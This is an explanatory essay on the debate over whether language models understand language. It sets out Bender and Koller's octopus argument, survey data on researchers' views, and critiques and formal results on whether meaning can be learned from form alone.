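# Do language models understand language? Emily Bender and Ray Mooney on meaning and reliability

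## What is being asked when people ask whether a language model understands?

A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and they write so fluently that many people say they understand what a user types. Linguists, computer scientists and philosophers have argued since about 2018 over whether "understand" is the right word. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argues that a system trained only on the form of language (its marks, sounds or strings of characters) cannot learn what the language means. Ray Mooney, a computer scientist who spent nearly forty years at the University of Texas at Austin, treats intelligence as a matter of degree, and finds the models impressive but prone to mistakes no person would make.

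The question is difficult partly because people mean different things by "understands". Two people can agree on every fact about how a model works and still disagree about whether it understands language. So it helps to establish those facts first.

### How a language model is made

The program works with tokens, which are whole words when the word is common and fragments when it is rare. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), gives the example of "Leiden", which one method cuts into "Lei" and "den". A widely used method, byte pair encoding, starts from single characters and keeps merging the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches a set size, so the cuts depend on frequency and not on meaning.

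Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Take the words "The capital of Australia is". A model might produce something like this (the numbers are invented, and each city counts as one token for simplicity):

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.80 |
| Sydney | 0.12 |
| a | 0.03 |
| Melbourne | 0.01 |
| all other tokens together | 0.04 |

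Training compares this forecast with the token that came next in the training text. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. If the token was "Canberra", the penalty is −ln 0.80, or about 0.22. If it was "Sydney", the penalty is −ln 0.12, or about 2.12. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the penalty would be slightly smaller next time. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens, and the largest models have more than a trillion parameters. The penalty depends on what the writer wrote, not on which city is the capital. If most of the training text had the capital wrong, the same procedure would teach the model to predict the error.

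To produce text, the program repeatedly picks a token, adds it to the text and predicts again. If it picked at random according to the probabilities in the table above, it would choose "Sydney" about one time in eight, but it would never choose "Sydney" if it always took the most likely token.

This first stage, pretraining, produces a model that continues text but is not yet very good at answering questions, so developers add post-training, usually in several parts. They train the model on instructions paired with good responses. They also collect human judgements of which answers are better, train a second model to predict those judgements, and tune the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. For mathematics and code, they can use a program to check solutions and set the reward, for instance +1 for a correct solution and −1 for an incorrect one.

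These additions matter to the dispute because Bender's argument is about systems trained on form alone. In slides summarizing her case, Bender (2026) writes of GPT-3 and its relatives that "their only input is form". Critics have reasonably asked whether a human rating or a passed software test counts as something beyond form.

Many current products also take images and sound as input, and many use tools. Van Duijn and colleagues describe such a product as a model plus a "harness", the ordinary code around the model that builds its prompts, calls a web browser or runs a program, and feeds the results back in. "Does it understand?" can therefore refer to the model alone or to the whole system, and the answers may differ. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, language models that had failed to coordinate played reasonably well once researchers added explicit steps for reasoning and checking.

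### Four questions in one word

Suppose a chatbot prints the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and someone asks whether it understood what it printed. That person could be asking whether the program connects the word "Canberra" to the city itself or only to other words. Philosophers call the relation between a name and the thing it names *reference*. AI researchers use the term *grounding* for a connection between words and something outside language, such as perception or action.

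Or the question could be about communicative intent, which is what a speaker wants to achieve or convey by saying something. A teacher who says the sentence wants the pupil to know something, but it is far from obvious that the chatbot wanted anything.

A third person may care only about reliability, meaning whether the answer is right and whether it would still be right tomorrow, if the question were phrased differently, or if it were asked about the capital of Kazakhstan. A fourth may be asking about consciousness, meaning whether there is "something it is like" to be the system, a phrase van Duijn and colleagues take from the philosopher Thomas Nagel.

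These questions can have different answers, so a "yes" to one needs further argument before it counts as a "yes" to another. A pocket calculator gets its sums right without intending anything by them. A confused passer-by who gives a traveller wrong directions still means every word. Most animals do poorly on tests of reading other minds or judging their own knowledge, as the same textbook points out, yet they are plausibly sentient.

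People on both sides of the dispute switch between them anyway. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, cite an AI researcher who held that Google's LaMDA chatbot understood many concepts and was also making progress toward consciousness. They illustrate the sceptical side with the word "tickle". A model can use the word but has never had the sensation, and on this view, understanding a tickle means mapping the word to that sensation. The example is persuasive, but it ties reference to felt experience, which suits "tickle" much better than "Canberra" or "prime number".

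Moore (2022), in *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, groups the participants in this debate by what they take understanding to be. Some, including Bender, think a barrier between syntax and meaning separates machines from humans. Others treat understanding as reliable performance, so a model that matches human performance also matches human understanding. Moore prefers to see understanding as a continuum, on which a system understands to the extent that it shows the same skills as people. Evidence that would settle the question for someone who cares about performance may do nothing to persuade someone who believes in the barrier.

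The discussion below covers reference, intent and reliability. It leaves out consciousness because researchers have no agreed way to measure it and Bender's argument about form does not depend on it.

### Bender and Mooney

Bender took her doctorate in linguistics at Stanford in 2000 and has taught at the University of Washington since 2003. Much of the work in Bender's *Curriculum Vitae* is in grammar engineering, writing out the rules of a language in enough detail for a computer to analyse sentences with them. She and her colleagues began the Grammar Matrix, her long-running project in this field, in 2002. A linguist fills in a questionnaire about how a language works, and the software turns the answers into a working grammar, as Bender (2024) explains in a talk to fellow linguists. In 2024 she was president of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society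 for language technology. In her presidential address, *ACL Is Not an AI Conference*, Bender (2024) distinguished machine learning, which she considers a source of useful techniques, from "AI", where she thinks the problems begin.

Mooney has treated the gap between words and things, which Bender writes about, as an engineering problem. According to the profile *The Professor Who Wanted a Robot* (Davidson, 2026), he decided at eight that he wanted to build robots, and at seventeen he wrote a paper calling high-level artificial intelligence "an imminent possibility". He arrived in Texas when researchers still built intelligent systems by coding logical rules by hand, and he has since published more than 200 papers, mostly on machine learning and language. His most recent course was a graduate seminar on grounded language processing, which connects language to vision, action and the physical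 world. He retired in August 2026 and plans to write a popular history of the field that starts with Claude Shannon's work in 1951.

### How the field split

Much of the story of the dispute comes from its participants. Quanta Magazine interviewed Bender, Mooney and 17 other current and former researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. The magazine selected and edited their recollections, so they are better evidence of the mood than of who was right.

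In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University remembered one of its inventors telling a room of academics, almost teasingly, how little the design drew on insights about language. The audience concluded that it was "all just hacks". Mooney led a reading group on the paper and it did not excite him, but his student Nazneen Rajani thought it looked like a turning point. Mooney still thinks the transformer is conceptually wrong for language, but says he had not realised what it could do with enough data.

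In October 2018, Google released BERT, a transformer that learned by filling in missing words. It broke many records on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers used to compare systems. One of these was called the General Language Understanding Evaluation. Mitchell and Krakauer observe that people who give tests such names assume that a high score requires understanding. Some researchers took the scores as evidence of understanding, while others suspected that the programs were exploiting accidental cues in the questions.

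Bender spent much of this period arguing on Twitter, including about a proposal to use BERT to fill in the blacked-out passages of the Mueller report, the US special counsel's report on Russian interference in the 2016 election. Alexander Koller, a computational linguist, suggested that he and Bender put an end to the matter by making the case in a peer-reviewed paper. Their 2020 paper, best known for a thought experiment about an octopus that eavesdrops on human messages, won an award at that year's ACL conference. "It did not put an end to it," Bender told Quanta. Julian Michael, then a doctoral student at Bender's university, wrote a paper-length rebuttal, and Bender read a draft and corrected some of his misreadings. Pavlick called the whole episode the "understanding wars".

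GPT-3 came out in June 2020, within weeks of the octopus paper, and was more than 100 times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2. Christopher Potts of Stanford set out to show with a few logic questions that it was a party trick, but after several tries he had to tell his group that it was more than that. Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania thought he could now reproduce in a month what had taken a doctoral student five years. Yejin Choi was more measured. She considered GPT-3's common-sense knowledge still noisy and estimated that about two-thirds of it was good, but GPT-2's had been close to zero. GPT-3's performance did not by itself refute the octopus paper's argument about meaning, but it made the paper's position harder to defend.

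The dispute widened in 2021, when Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues published the "stochastic parrots" paper on the risks of ever larger models. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India thought several of its points were overdue, but she disliked how the whole community took sides over it, and left Twitter because of the stress. Julie Kallini, then an undergraduate, saw people she looked up to on opposite sides and did not know which side to join. By then the dispute over meaning had become mixed up with disputes about corporate secrecy and whether building bigger models was worthwhile science. Colleagues also took a researcher's opinion on whether models understand as a sign of which camp that researcher belonged to.

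### What the 2022 survey asked

In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed NLP researchers about a list of contested statements for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). The statement on understanding was "Some generative model trained only on text, given enough data and computational resources ..." Of those who took a side, 51 percent agreed.

Moore leaves out that wording and reports that 51 percent "thought LMs understand language", which is close to the short label that Michael and colleagues use in their write-up but did not show to respondents. The full statement is about what *some* model *could* do with *enough* data, so one could agree with it and still hold that no model in 2022 understood language. Disagreeing, as nearly half of the respondents were inclined to do, meant taking the strong position that no amount of text and computing power would ever be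 enough, which is close to what Bender maintains.

The survey also deliberately left "understand" undefined, and respondents were to answer according to how they thought the community should use the word. Many complained about this, though only 3 to 5 percent called any of the questions on understanding ill-posed. So the 51 percent very likely includes some people who meant reliability and others who meant reference. On a related question, agreement rose to 67 percent for models that could also train on images or on sensor and actuator data, which suggests that a fair number of the doubters were worried about grounding. Only 36 percent agreed that text-only tests could, even in principle, measure how well a model understands, so some respondents must have believed that a model could learn to understand from text but that no text-only test could measure that understanding.

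Although 480 people completed the survey, the published results cover only the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers at ACL venues in the previous three years, about 5 percent of everyone who qualified. (Mitchell and Krakauer quote the statement correctly but give 480 as the number behind the result.) Agreement also varied widely by group. It was 61 percent among respondents in the United States and 31 percent in Europe, and 58 percent among men and 37 percent among women. The United States accounted for 58 percent of respondents but only 35 percent of ACL members. Weighting US responses to match that share would lower overall agreement to roughly 45 percent, so "51 percent" should not be read as a slim majority of the field.

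A later survey does not reliably show that opinion has shifted since 2022. Between November 2024 and January 2025, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, collected complete answers from 303 researchers in several disciplines. Asked which abilities current systems lack, only about a third ticked understanding, which Højer and colleagues contrast with the even split of 2022. But the earlier survey asked what a text-only model could ever do, while the later one asked people to tick boxes about present systems, and leaving a box unticked is weak evidence that someone believes the systems have that ability. In the same list, 47 percent did not tick embodiment, although chatbots have no bodies. Only about 29 percent of respondents agreed that the systems were intelligent, and when asked to judge a range of creatures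 and machines, the group placed them between ants and amoebas.

In March 2025 Bender debated whether chatbots really understand with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, lead author of a 2023 paper that reported "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), Bender said that human understanding draws on context and cues from the speaker, and that a chatbot's output makes sense only because its readers make sense of it. Bubeck said that understanding is in the eye of the beholder, and that the way to judge it is to interact with the system and see how deep it can go. They were talking mostly about different things, intent for Bender and performance for Bubeck.

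## Why does Bender say that form alone cannot teach meaning?

Bender's emphasis on intent in that debate goes back to the octopus paper, *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), which argues that a system cannot learn meaning from form alone. NLU stands for natural language understanding, and "climbing" refers to Bender and Koller's worry that researchers, who were beating one benchmark after another, might be climbing the wrong hill.

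The way people wrote about BERT provoked Bender and Koller. BERT's inventors had described training "a model that understands sentence relationships". Bender and Koller thought this was a gross overclaim if "understands" had its ordinary human sense. If it was a technical term, they thought somebody should have defined it, so they began by defining their own terms.

### Meaning as a set of pairs

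Form, for them, also covers the movements of a speaker's mouth or a signer's hands. Let E be the set of expressions in a language and I the set of communicative intents that people have, such as passing on information, asking for something or just being sociable. Meaning is then a relation:

M ⊆ E × I

E × I contains every possible pairing of an expression with an intent. M contains only the pairs in which people can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. Understanding means getting from e to i. Bender's University of Washington course slides from May 2023, *Linguistic semantics and NLP*, add "in a context" to this definition, which is useful because most expressions pair with many intents.

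Conventional meaning is a separate relation, C ⊆ E × S, which pairs expressions with their conventional meanings. An expression's conventional meaning, s, is whatever stays constant about it across all the contexts in which people use it. Linguists have competing theories of what s looks like, and Bender and Koller do not choose between them. They require only that s have an interpretation, such as a way to test its truth against a model of the world. So C also connects language to something outside language.

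Take the sentence "Is it raining?" In a lecture in February 2026, Bender used a short dialogue that she and Alex Lascarides had published in 2019. One person wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks whether it is raining. The other says yes. The first concludes that the other thinks she should take the umbrella, and is told, "I didn't say that." The conventional meaning of the question is roughly a request to know whether rain is falling at that time and place. The intent varies with the situation:

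| Situation | What the speaker wants |
|---|---|
| Standing at the door, looking at an umbrella | To decide whether to take it |
| Washing is hanging outside | Someone to bring it in |
| There is a drumming noise on the roof | To know what the noise is |

That is one pair in C and three in M. The speaker starts with an intent and picks an expression whose conventional meaning suits it. The listener recovers the conventional meaning, then uses what they know about the situation and the speaker to work out the intent. In the lecture, Bender said that conventional meaning, common sense and the link to what came before together determine what a speaker is publicly committed to, and that anything else takes more reasoning. "Yes" commits the second speaker to the claim that it is raining, but the advice about the umbrella is the first speaker's own inference.

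Sometimes the conventional meaning of the words tells the listener only a little of what the speaker means. Bender and Koller borrow an example from the psychologist Herbert Clark, "Never ask two China trips to the same party", in which a "China trip" is someone who has recently returned from China.

Intent is also different from truth. Someone who lies about the rain still has a communicative intent, and a listener who works out that intent has understood the sentence.

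### The argument step by step

Bender and Koller do not number their premises, but the argument comes to this:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intents, and conventional meaning also relates expressions to something outside language. (Definition)
2. A language model is a system trained only to predict strings, so its training data contain only form. (Definition)
3. Form alone does not carry enough signal for a learner to work out either relation. (Claim about learning)
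4. So a language model cannot learn meaning, and cannot understand in the sense defined above. (Conclusion)

A critic can reject the definition of meaning, but then the two sides are talking about different things. The argument depends most on the third premise, which does not follow from the first. Even if meaning links two columns of a table and the learner sees only one of them, the learner might still work out the other, because people often infer things they have never observed from the traces those things leave. Guerzhoy (2024) makes this objection in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* with the example of astronomers, who worked out how the heavens move without being able to touch anything in them.

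Bender and Koller accept that text carries traces of what people meant. They describe messages as a "projection" of the writers' intents into linguistic forms. But they claim that no learner, however clever, could reverse the projection from the forms alone, no matter how much text it had. This is a strong claim because it is supposed to hold for every possible design of language model, and they offer thought experiments to make it plausible.

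### The octopus

Two fluent English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and chat by telegraph over an underwater cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus who cannot visit or see the islands, taps the cable. He knows no English, but he is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time he can predict with great accuracy how B will answer A. He also notices that certain words turn up in similar contexts and may guess that they are partly interchangeable. But he has never seen the things A and B write about, so if someone put a coconut, a rope and a nail in front of him, he could not tell which was the coconut.

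One day O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. The question is whether A will notice. Bender and Koller call this a weak form of the Turing test because A has no reason to suspect that B has been replaced. In the standard test, a judge exchanges written messages with a machine and tries to tell it from a human.

O does well at first because most of what A and B send each other is small talk. In the University of Washington slides, one islander admires the sunset and the other says it looks like a lava lamp. Messages like these are mainly social, so O only has to reply coherently, which it can do using patterns in earlier messages. Bender and Koller therefore expect a system trained on form to be a decent chatbot, and a pleasant conversation with one is not evidence against their argument.

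Then A invents a coconut catapult. She sends B detailed instructions for building one, and asks how it went and what could be better. O does not know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so he could not build the catapult even if he had the materials. But he may recognise that the message resembles older ones about mangos and nails, to which B often replied, "Cool idea, great job!", and send the same reply. A may well be satisfied, because she assumes that she is talking to B and that B means something by his words. For Bender and Koller, any sense in O's messages comes from A's reading of them. They also point to ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s that people became attached to even though they knew it was a program.

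Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks B how to make a weapon. To help, O would have to connect her words to actual sticks and an actual bear, and here, Bender and Koller say, he would fail the test, except that the bear eats A before she notices. (The ending is gentler in Weil (2023), in *You Are Not a Parrot*, a magazine profile of Bender that retells the story. There A "feels duped" and the octopus is exposed.)

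The bear example is a rather messy test of whether O understands meaning. Bender and Koller say themselves that the task also requires reasoning and creative thinking. Plenty of people who know what a bear is wouldn't know how to fend one off with a couple of sticks, so O could fail because it doesn't know what the words mean or because the problem is hard.

O has also read only what two people wrote to each other, while a modern language model has read a great deal about bears. Bender and Koller reply that the quantity of text doesn't matter, because O may listen for as long as he likes. People keep forming new intents about a changing world, they say, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and responses. But they treat memorising as his only option, when he already generalises a little by grouping coconuts with mangos. Their critics dispute how far a learner could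 get by generalising from text.

Bender and Koller use the story to predict that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive" Turing test. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) does not refute this prediction, since GPT-4 had post-training and one can always ask for a more sensitive test.

### Java programs and jumping dogs

Because the octopus has to solve practical problems as well as learn English, Bender and Koller add two narrower examples. One uses Java, a programming language. Programs are useful here because they are close to unambiguous, so the gap between conventional meaning and intent hardly matters. The meaning of a Java program is the function from its inputs to its outputs. For example, here is a small piece of Java:

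`int twice(int x) { return x + x; }`

The meaning of a Java program that doubles a number is the function that turns 4 into 8, 5 into 10 and so on. The meaning relation for Java, J ⊆ E × I, pairs every program with its function.

Suppose someone trains a language model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The model can be of any type and train for any length of time, but it sees only code, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs. Then they ask it what a particular program will output. Bender and Koller call the test "ridiculous" and "patently unfair", and they mean it to be. It is unfair because nothing in the training data shows what a computer does with the code, and they think the form of English likewise doesn't show what English speakers refer to.

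Colleagues pointed out a problem with this example to Bender and Koller before publication. Code on GitHub includes unit tests, which are short checks that a program does what it should. A test for the program above might be `assertEquals(8, twice(4))`, which means that an input of 4 should give 8. So the training text does contain inputs and outputs. Bender and Koller concede that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developer has equipped it to identify and interpret them, which they count as partial grounding.

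This is one of the weaker replies in the paper. To a language model, a unit test is more text to predict. If the number comes after the program and its input, training penalizes the model for predicting the wrong one, which puts some pressure on it to learn what `twice` does, even if it isn't specially equipped to interpret tests. Researchers have since trained models on programs to find out whether they really learn this.

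In the other example, the model learns from English text and a large set of photographs, but nothing connects the two. Someone then shows it a picture and asks how many of the dogs are jumping, or tells it that Kim looked at the picture and said "What a cute dog!" and asks it to mark what is cute. Bender and Koller think the model lacks evidence about which words go with which pictures, even though it has had plenty of words and plenty of pictures of dogs.

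### What GPT-2 did with the bear

In December 2019 Bender and Koller tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, using a version with 774 million parameters for most of their tests. They first typed A's plea for help into an online demo, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Then they wrote a fuller prompt in which a man called Robinson asks a survivalist for advice. This was the best pairing they found. When they made Crocodile Dundee the adviser, the advice was "Just hug it and die." They printed the first five continuations of the Robinson prompt without selecting among them. In one, the survivalist tells Robinson to punch the bear with a stick, run to the store, and later give the bear all of the sticks. In another, the advice is to strap the sticks to his chest and run away. In a third, it is to put them over his head, after which his heart will stop and he will feel no fear.

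They thought GPT-2 had learned which activities go with bears and sticks in text, but could not connect any of this to reality. That describes the output fairly, but a model that was just too small would have given similar answers. Five bad answers from GPT-2 therefore could not show what language models in general are unable to learn.

Bender and Koller also asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". Four of the five continuations gave a number (seven, six, ten and five), and the fifth gave none. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only on text prediction. This proved wrong almost at once. GPT-3, which also learned by text prediction alone, did well at three-digit arithmetic, and Guerzhoy cites later work in which small transformers learned to add. He takes this as a sign that nobody understands very well what,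 if anything, stops a system from learning about the world through observation.

There is much less evidence about how newer systems handle the bear. In a question included in the University of Washington slides, a student says that GPT-4 "definitely outputs more appropriate responses for the bear situation", but the slides do not include those responses. The student is probably right, but GPT-4 is not a pure language model in the paper's sense, so a good answer from it would not directly test the claim.

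If a pure language model learned to add, one could conclude either that it learned something about numbers from form or that adding does not require meaning. Bender and Koller gave the second kind of answer in a similar case. Researchers had started to build translation systems from separate texts in two languages, with no translated sentence pairs. Bender and Koller wrote that if such a system became as accurate as an ordinary one, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding. That reply is consistent, but each time someone uses it, there is one fewer task on which their argument implies that a model will fail.

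### What the paper takes from Searle and Harnad

The octopus thought experiment draws on an earlier one by the philosopher John Searle. In 1980 he imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following rules in a library of books. From outside, the room seems to understand Chinese, but Searle held that nothing inside it does. Bender and Koller take from him the warning that a system that only manipulates symbols can give convincing answers.

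Bender and Koller disagree with Searle about how well such a system could perform. Searle assumes that its answers are as good as a native speaker's. Bender and Koller think this assumption fails for a system that has learned only from form, and that its language will sooner or later diverge from that of someone who means what they write. The person in Searle's room is given the rules, while O has to work them out from the messages. Searle's argument is about whether following a program could ever amount to understanding. Bender and Koller's is about what a learner can get out of its data, which makes it easier to test and to refute.

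They take the symbol grounding problem from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who named it in 1990. Someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese dictionary would find every word defined by more Chinese words, and would never learn what any of them mean. In *Can ChatGPT Be Grounded Top-Down?*, a conversation with the chatbot on his blog, Harnad describes a solution in which learners first connect some words directly to categories of things by seeing and handling them. Once they have the smallest set of words from which they can define all the others, they can learn the rest through definitions and descriptions.

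Bender and Koller's idea of grounding is broader and more social. They connect expressions to what a person is trying to do, and the person may be talking about a bank account, a file system or something imaginary. Seeing and handling objects would help O with "coconut", but it would not by itself tell him that someone who asks about the rain wants the washing brought in. Both views still allow a learner who has some grounding to learn a lot from text. Similarly, according to the University of Washington slides, people learn a language in the company of others and can then use it with someone who is not there. This is how an adult can learn about Kazakhstan from a book.

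### How children learn

Bender and Koller reject the common objection that children learn a language just by listening to it. Catherine Snow and colleagues mentioned in passing in a 1976 study that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Patricia Kuhl reported in 2007 that infants in English-speaking homes could learn to tell Mandarin speech sounds apart from brief sessions with a live speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio.

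Word learning seems to depend on joint attention, in which a child and an adult attend to the same thing and both know it. In work Dare Baldwin described in 1995, toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a new word when the speaker was attending to an object with them, but not when the speaker was behind a screen. Michael Tomasello and Michael Farrar found in 1986 that toddlers had larger vocabularies when their caregivers named whatever the child was already looking at. In a 2005 study by Rechele Brooks and Andrew Meltzoff, babies who followed an adult's gaze more at 10 or 11 months, while making sounds themselves, understood more words seven or eight months later.

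These studies are good evidence against the claim that children learn language just by listening, but they give less support to premise 3. Bender and Koller conclude that since children do not learn meaning from form alone, "we should not expect machines to do so either". Kuhl's study shows that this inference is risky. The infants could not learn from recordings to tell speech sounds apart, even though that is a matter of form, while language models learn the form of a language very well without social interaction. So children's failure to learn something in a particular way is weak evidence that a machine would fail too.

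Television provides more than form because it pairs words with pictures. If it is not enough to teach a child language, then the child needs interaction as well as something to look at. But Bender and Koller allow that a machine might learn some meaning from text with photographs, so they do not require machines to have everything a child needs.

Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, disagreed with Bender even about how children learn when the two appeared on a panel in July 2022. According to Weil, Bender said that children learn in a relationship with their caregivers, while Manning described their learning as "self-supervised", like a language model's. He acknowledged that people also communicate with their faces and gestures, but thought this added only marginal information.

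### Which systems the argument covers

Bender and Koller's paper does not rule out a machine that understands language. They even think large language models may become important parts of one. Their argument is about systems trained only on form, and they accept a fairly wide range of data as more than form. Photographs paired with text would count, as would recorded conversations with notes on whether the speakers succeeded, or with signals such as eye gaze or stress.

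Bender and Koller also exempt some training data that is entirely text. In one common kind, people label pairs of sentences according to whether the first implies the second. "Kim has a dog" and "Kim has a pet" would get the label "entailed". They say that a sophisticated enough model might learn some aspects of meaning from such data, because the labels add information about how the sentences are related. Elsewhere in the paper they are less sure, and allow that such a system could also be seen as finding examples of a relation without understanding the text.

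By that standard, much of what developers now do in post-training goes beyond form. Human ratings of a chatbot's answers closely resemble notes on whether a conversation succeeded. When a developer runs a model's code and rewards the model for correct results, the model gets evidence about outputs, which the Java example leaves out by design. Captioned images supply the connection between words and pictures that was missing from the dog example.

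The 2020 argument therefore applies directly to GPT-2, to GPT-3 as OpenAI first released it, and to the pretraining of a text-only model today. It extends to the current versions of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini only if their other training carries too little information about what people intend. That may be true, but nothing in the paper establishes it. Bender and Koller say that a system with grounding data could learn meaning "to the extent that the communicative intent is represented in that data", but they do not say how to measure that extent.

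## Does the argument from form to meaning hold?

Critics of the octopus paper have mostly accepted that the language models of 2020 were trained only on text. Some argue that text carries enough information for a learner to work out what it means, but they have to explain how a learner could do this. Others reject the definition of meaning that creates the problem, and they need to offer a better one.

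### What an eavesdropper could work out

In *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020), a rebuttal that Bender read in draft, Julian Michael argues that text may carry enough signal, against Bender and Koller's third premise that form alone gives too little. He starts from the fact that statistical methods often recover things missing from their data. His example is the hidden Markov model, a standard tool for inferring unobserved states from the outputs they tend to produce. Suppose someone reads a diary that records only what its owner wore each day. The reader may work out that there are two kinds of day, one of boots and one of sandals, and how often each follows the other. The reader would still need to learn which kind is wet, but one look out of the window on a boots day would show that.

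Michael applies this to the octopus, O, using colour words. O has worked out from the messages where every colour word falls on three scales: light to dark, warm to cool, and saturated to washed out. But he doesn't know what light, warm or saturated colours look like. He swims ashore, and A shows him both ends of each scale. O can now pick out lavender, although A never showed it to him. Michael asks when O learned what "lavender" means, and finds it hard to accept any answer except "partly underwater, and partly on land".

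O could need to learn very little on land. If he knew that his three scales matched three ways colours vary, there would be 3! = 6 ways to pair them up and 2³ = 8 ways to choose which end is which, so 48 possibilities. Six yes-or-no answers would be enough to find the right one, and he would then know what every colour word means.

Bender accepted some of this in an online discussion of the paper. She said someone with a "toe hold" in a language could combine it with the patterns in text and "get a long ways", though she did not want to say that this was easy or that any such system existed. So the disagreement is partly about how much of a toehold is needed.

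Michael thinks it could be quite small. Even without unit tests, code contains clues about what it does. For instance, programmers nearly always look up list items by a number within the list's length, which is indirect evidence about the arithmetic that produced the number. Every learner also starts with a preference for some kinds of explanation. Guerzhoy thinks the useful preference is Occam's razor, which would lead O to choose the simplest theory of the world above the sea that explains the messages. Without it, O would have a practically infinite number of theories to choose from. Guerzhoy also asks his students to imagine that O feels the tides and notices which words come and go with them. He allows that this may be cheating, since O is then observing something A and B talk about, and asks whether a constant such as π could serve the same purpose.

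Guerzhoy's comparison with astronomers is less helpful. Astronomers could see the planets and needed a theory that would predict more of what they saw. The equivalent for O is predicting more messages, which Bender and Koller already grant that he can do, but connecting those messages to coconuts is a further step.

Text is also a distorted record of the world, because people are more likely to mention a banana's colour when the banana is blue. Michael cites a test by Allyson Ettinger in which BERT's top two suggestions for completing "A robin is not a" were "robin" and "bird". He defends BERT by pointing out that its task was to guess words, not to state truths. But he later uses the same point against the models, arguing that a model might store what encyclopaedias report, what most people believe or what American schools teach. All of these overlap heavily with the facts, but text prediction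 does not single out what is true.

Bender and Koller called it "hopeless" to reconstruct intents from forms alone. That looks too strong, since text contains a lot of structure that a learner can find. They have a better case for the narrower claim that something other than text must connect this structure to the world.

### What true assertions can teach

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) expressed part of this dispute mathematically in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. They imagined a learner that can ask whether two expressions have the same value in a given context and always gets a true answer. They call such a question an assertion query, after the `assert` statements programmers write in tests. The guaranteed true answers give the learner an advantage, because real text contains lies and mistakes.

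Write ⟦e | κ⟧ for the value of an expression e in a context κ, where the context is the text before and after it. The learner, μ, may ask a finite number of questions and must then turn each expression into a representation, μ(e). A second program, δ, cannot ask anything. It sees only the representations and the context, and has to decide whether two expressions have the same value:

⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧ if and only if δ(μ(e), μ(e′) | κ) answers yes

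If δ is right for every pair of expressions in every context, the learner "emulates" the meaning of the language. This requires the learner to identify which expressions match, but not what they refer to.

Merrill and colleagues proved that a learner can always do this if each expression has the same value wherever it appears, a property they call strong transparency. Take a language of whole numbers and plus signs. To represent "2+6", the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and queries whether each one equals "2+6". The first match is "8", so the learner stores the position of "8" in the list. It stores the same position for "3+5", so δ can match the two sums without the learner needing to know what eight is. The search always ends because the list includes the original expression, which equals itself.

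The method can fail when an expression changes its value with its context, as variables do in code and pronouns do in English. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of languages in which a short program checks whether a number n is less than M. The program shows n, but M is a secret number that stays fixed throughout the language and may be infinite. The learner has to find out whether the result of the check always matches "True". Suppose it tries values of n up to a million, gets a yes every time, and stops:

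| n | Is n < M if M is infinite? | Is n < M if M is 1,000,001? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | True | True |
| 1,000,000 | True | True |
| 1,000,001 | True | False |

The system gets the same answers to its questions in both languages, so it stores the same representations for both and must be wrong about one of them. Asking more questions doesn't help, because there is always a larger M for which the answers would have been the same. Merrill and colleagues compare M to a cryptographic key. Anyone who knows M can work out every program in the language.

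They present this as strengthening Bender and Koller's view that assertions in code may not be enough, and in this model it does. But the impossibility depends on M having no upper limit and on the learner never being allowed a mistake. As they note, if n has a maximum, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for a maximum of a million. A person who got only the same answers would also fail in the unlimited case, so the theorem separates learners who have some other source of information about M from those who do not, rather than people from machines.

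Merrill and colleagues do not claim to have proved anything about English. They expect English to be harder than code, if anything, because the meaning of a word like "that" can depend on the state of the world as well as on the surrounding text.

The theorems also don't show what a real language model will learn. Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, trained a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 on pairs of logical formulas with the same value, such as (T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F), where both sides are false. No line of the training data gave a formula's value outright. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads information from a model's internal activity, to judge whether two new formulas had the same value. The probe was right 98.8 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for a probe on an untrained model.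 When they changed the language so that a symbol's value depended on its context, accuracy fell to 79.9 percent. The gap between the two languages was smaller, 97 against 91 percent, when they tested the model directly on the value of single formulas, though those scores varied a lot with the wording of the test.

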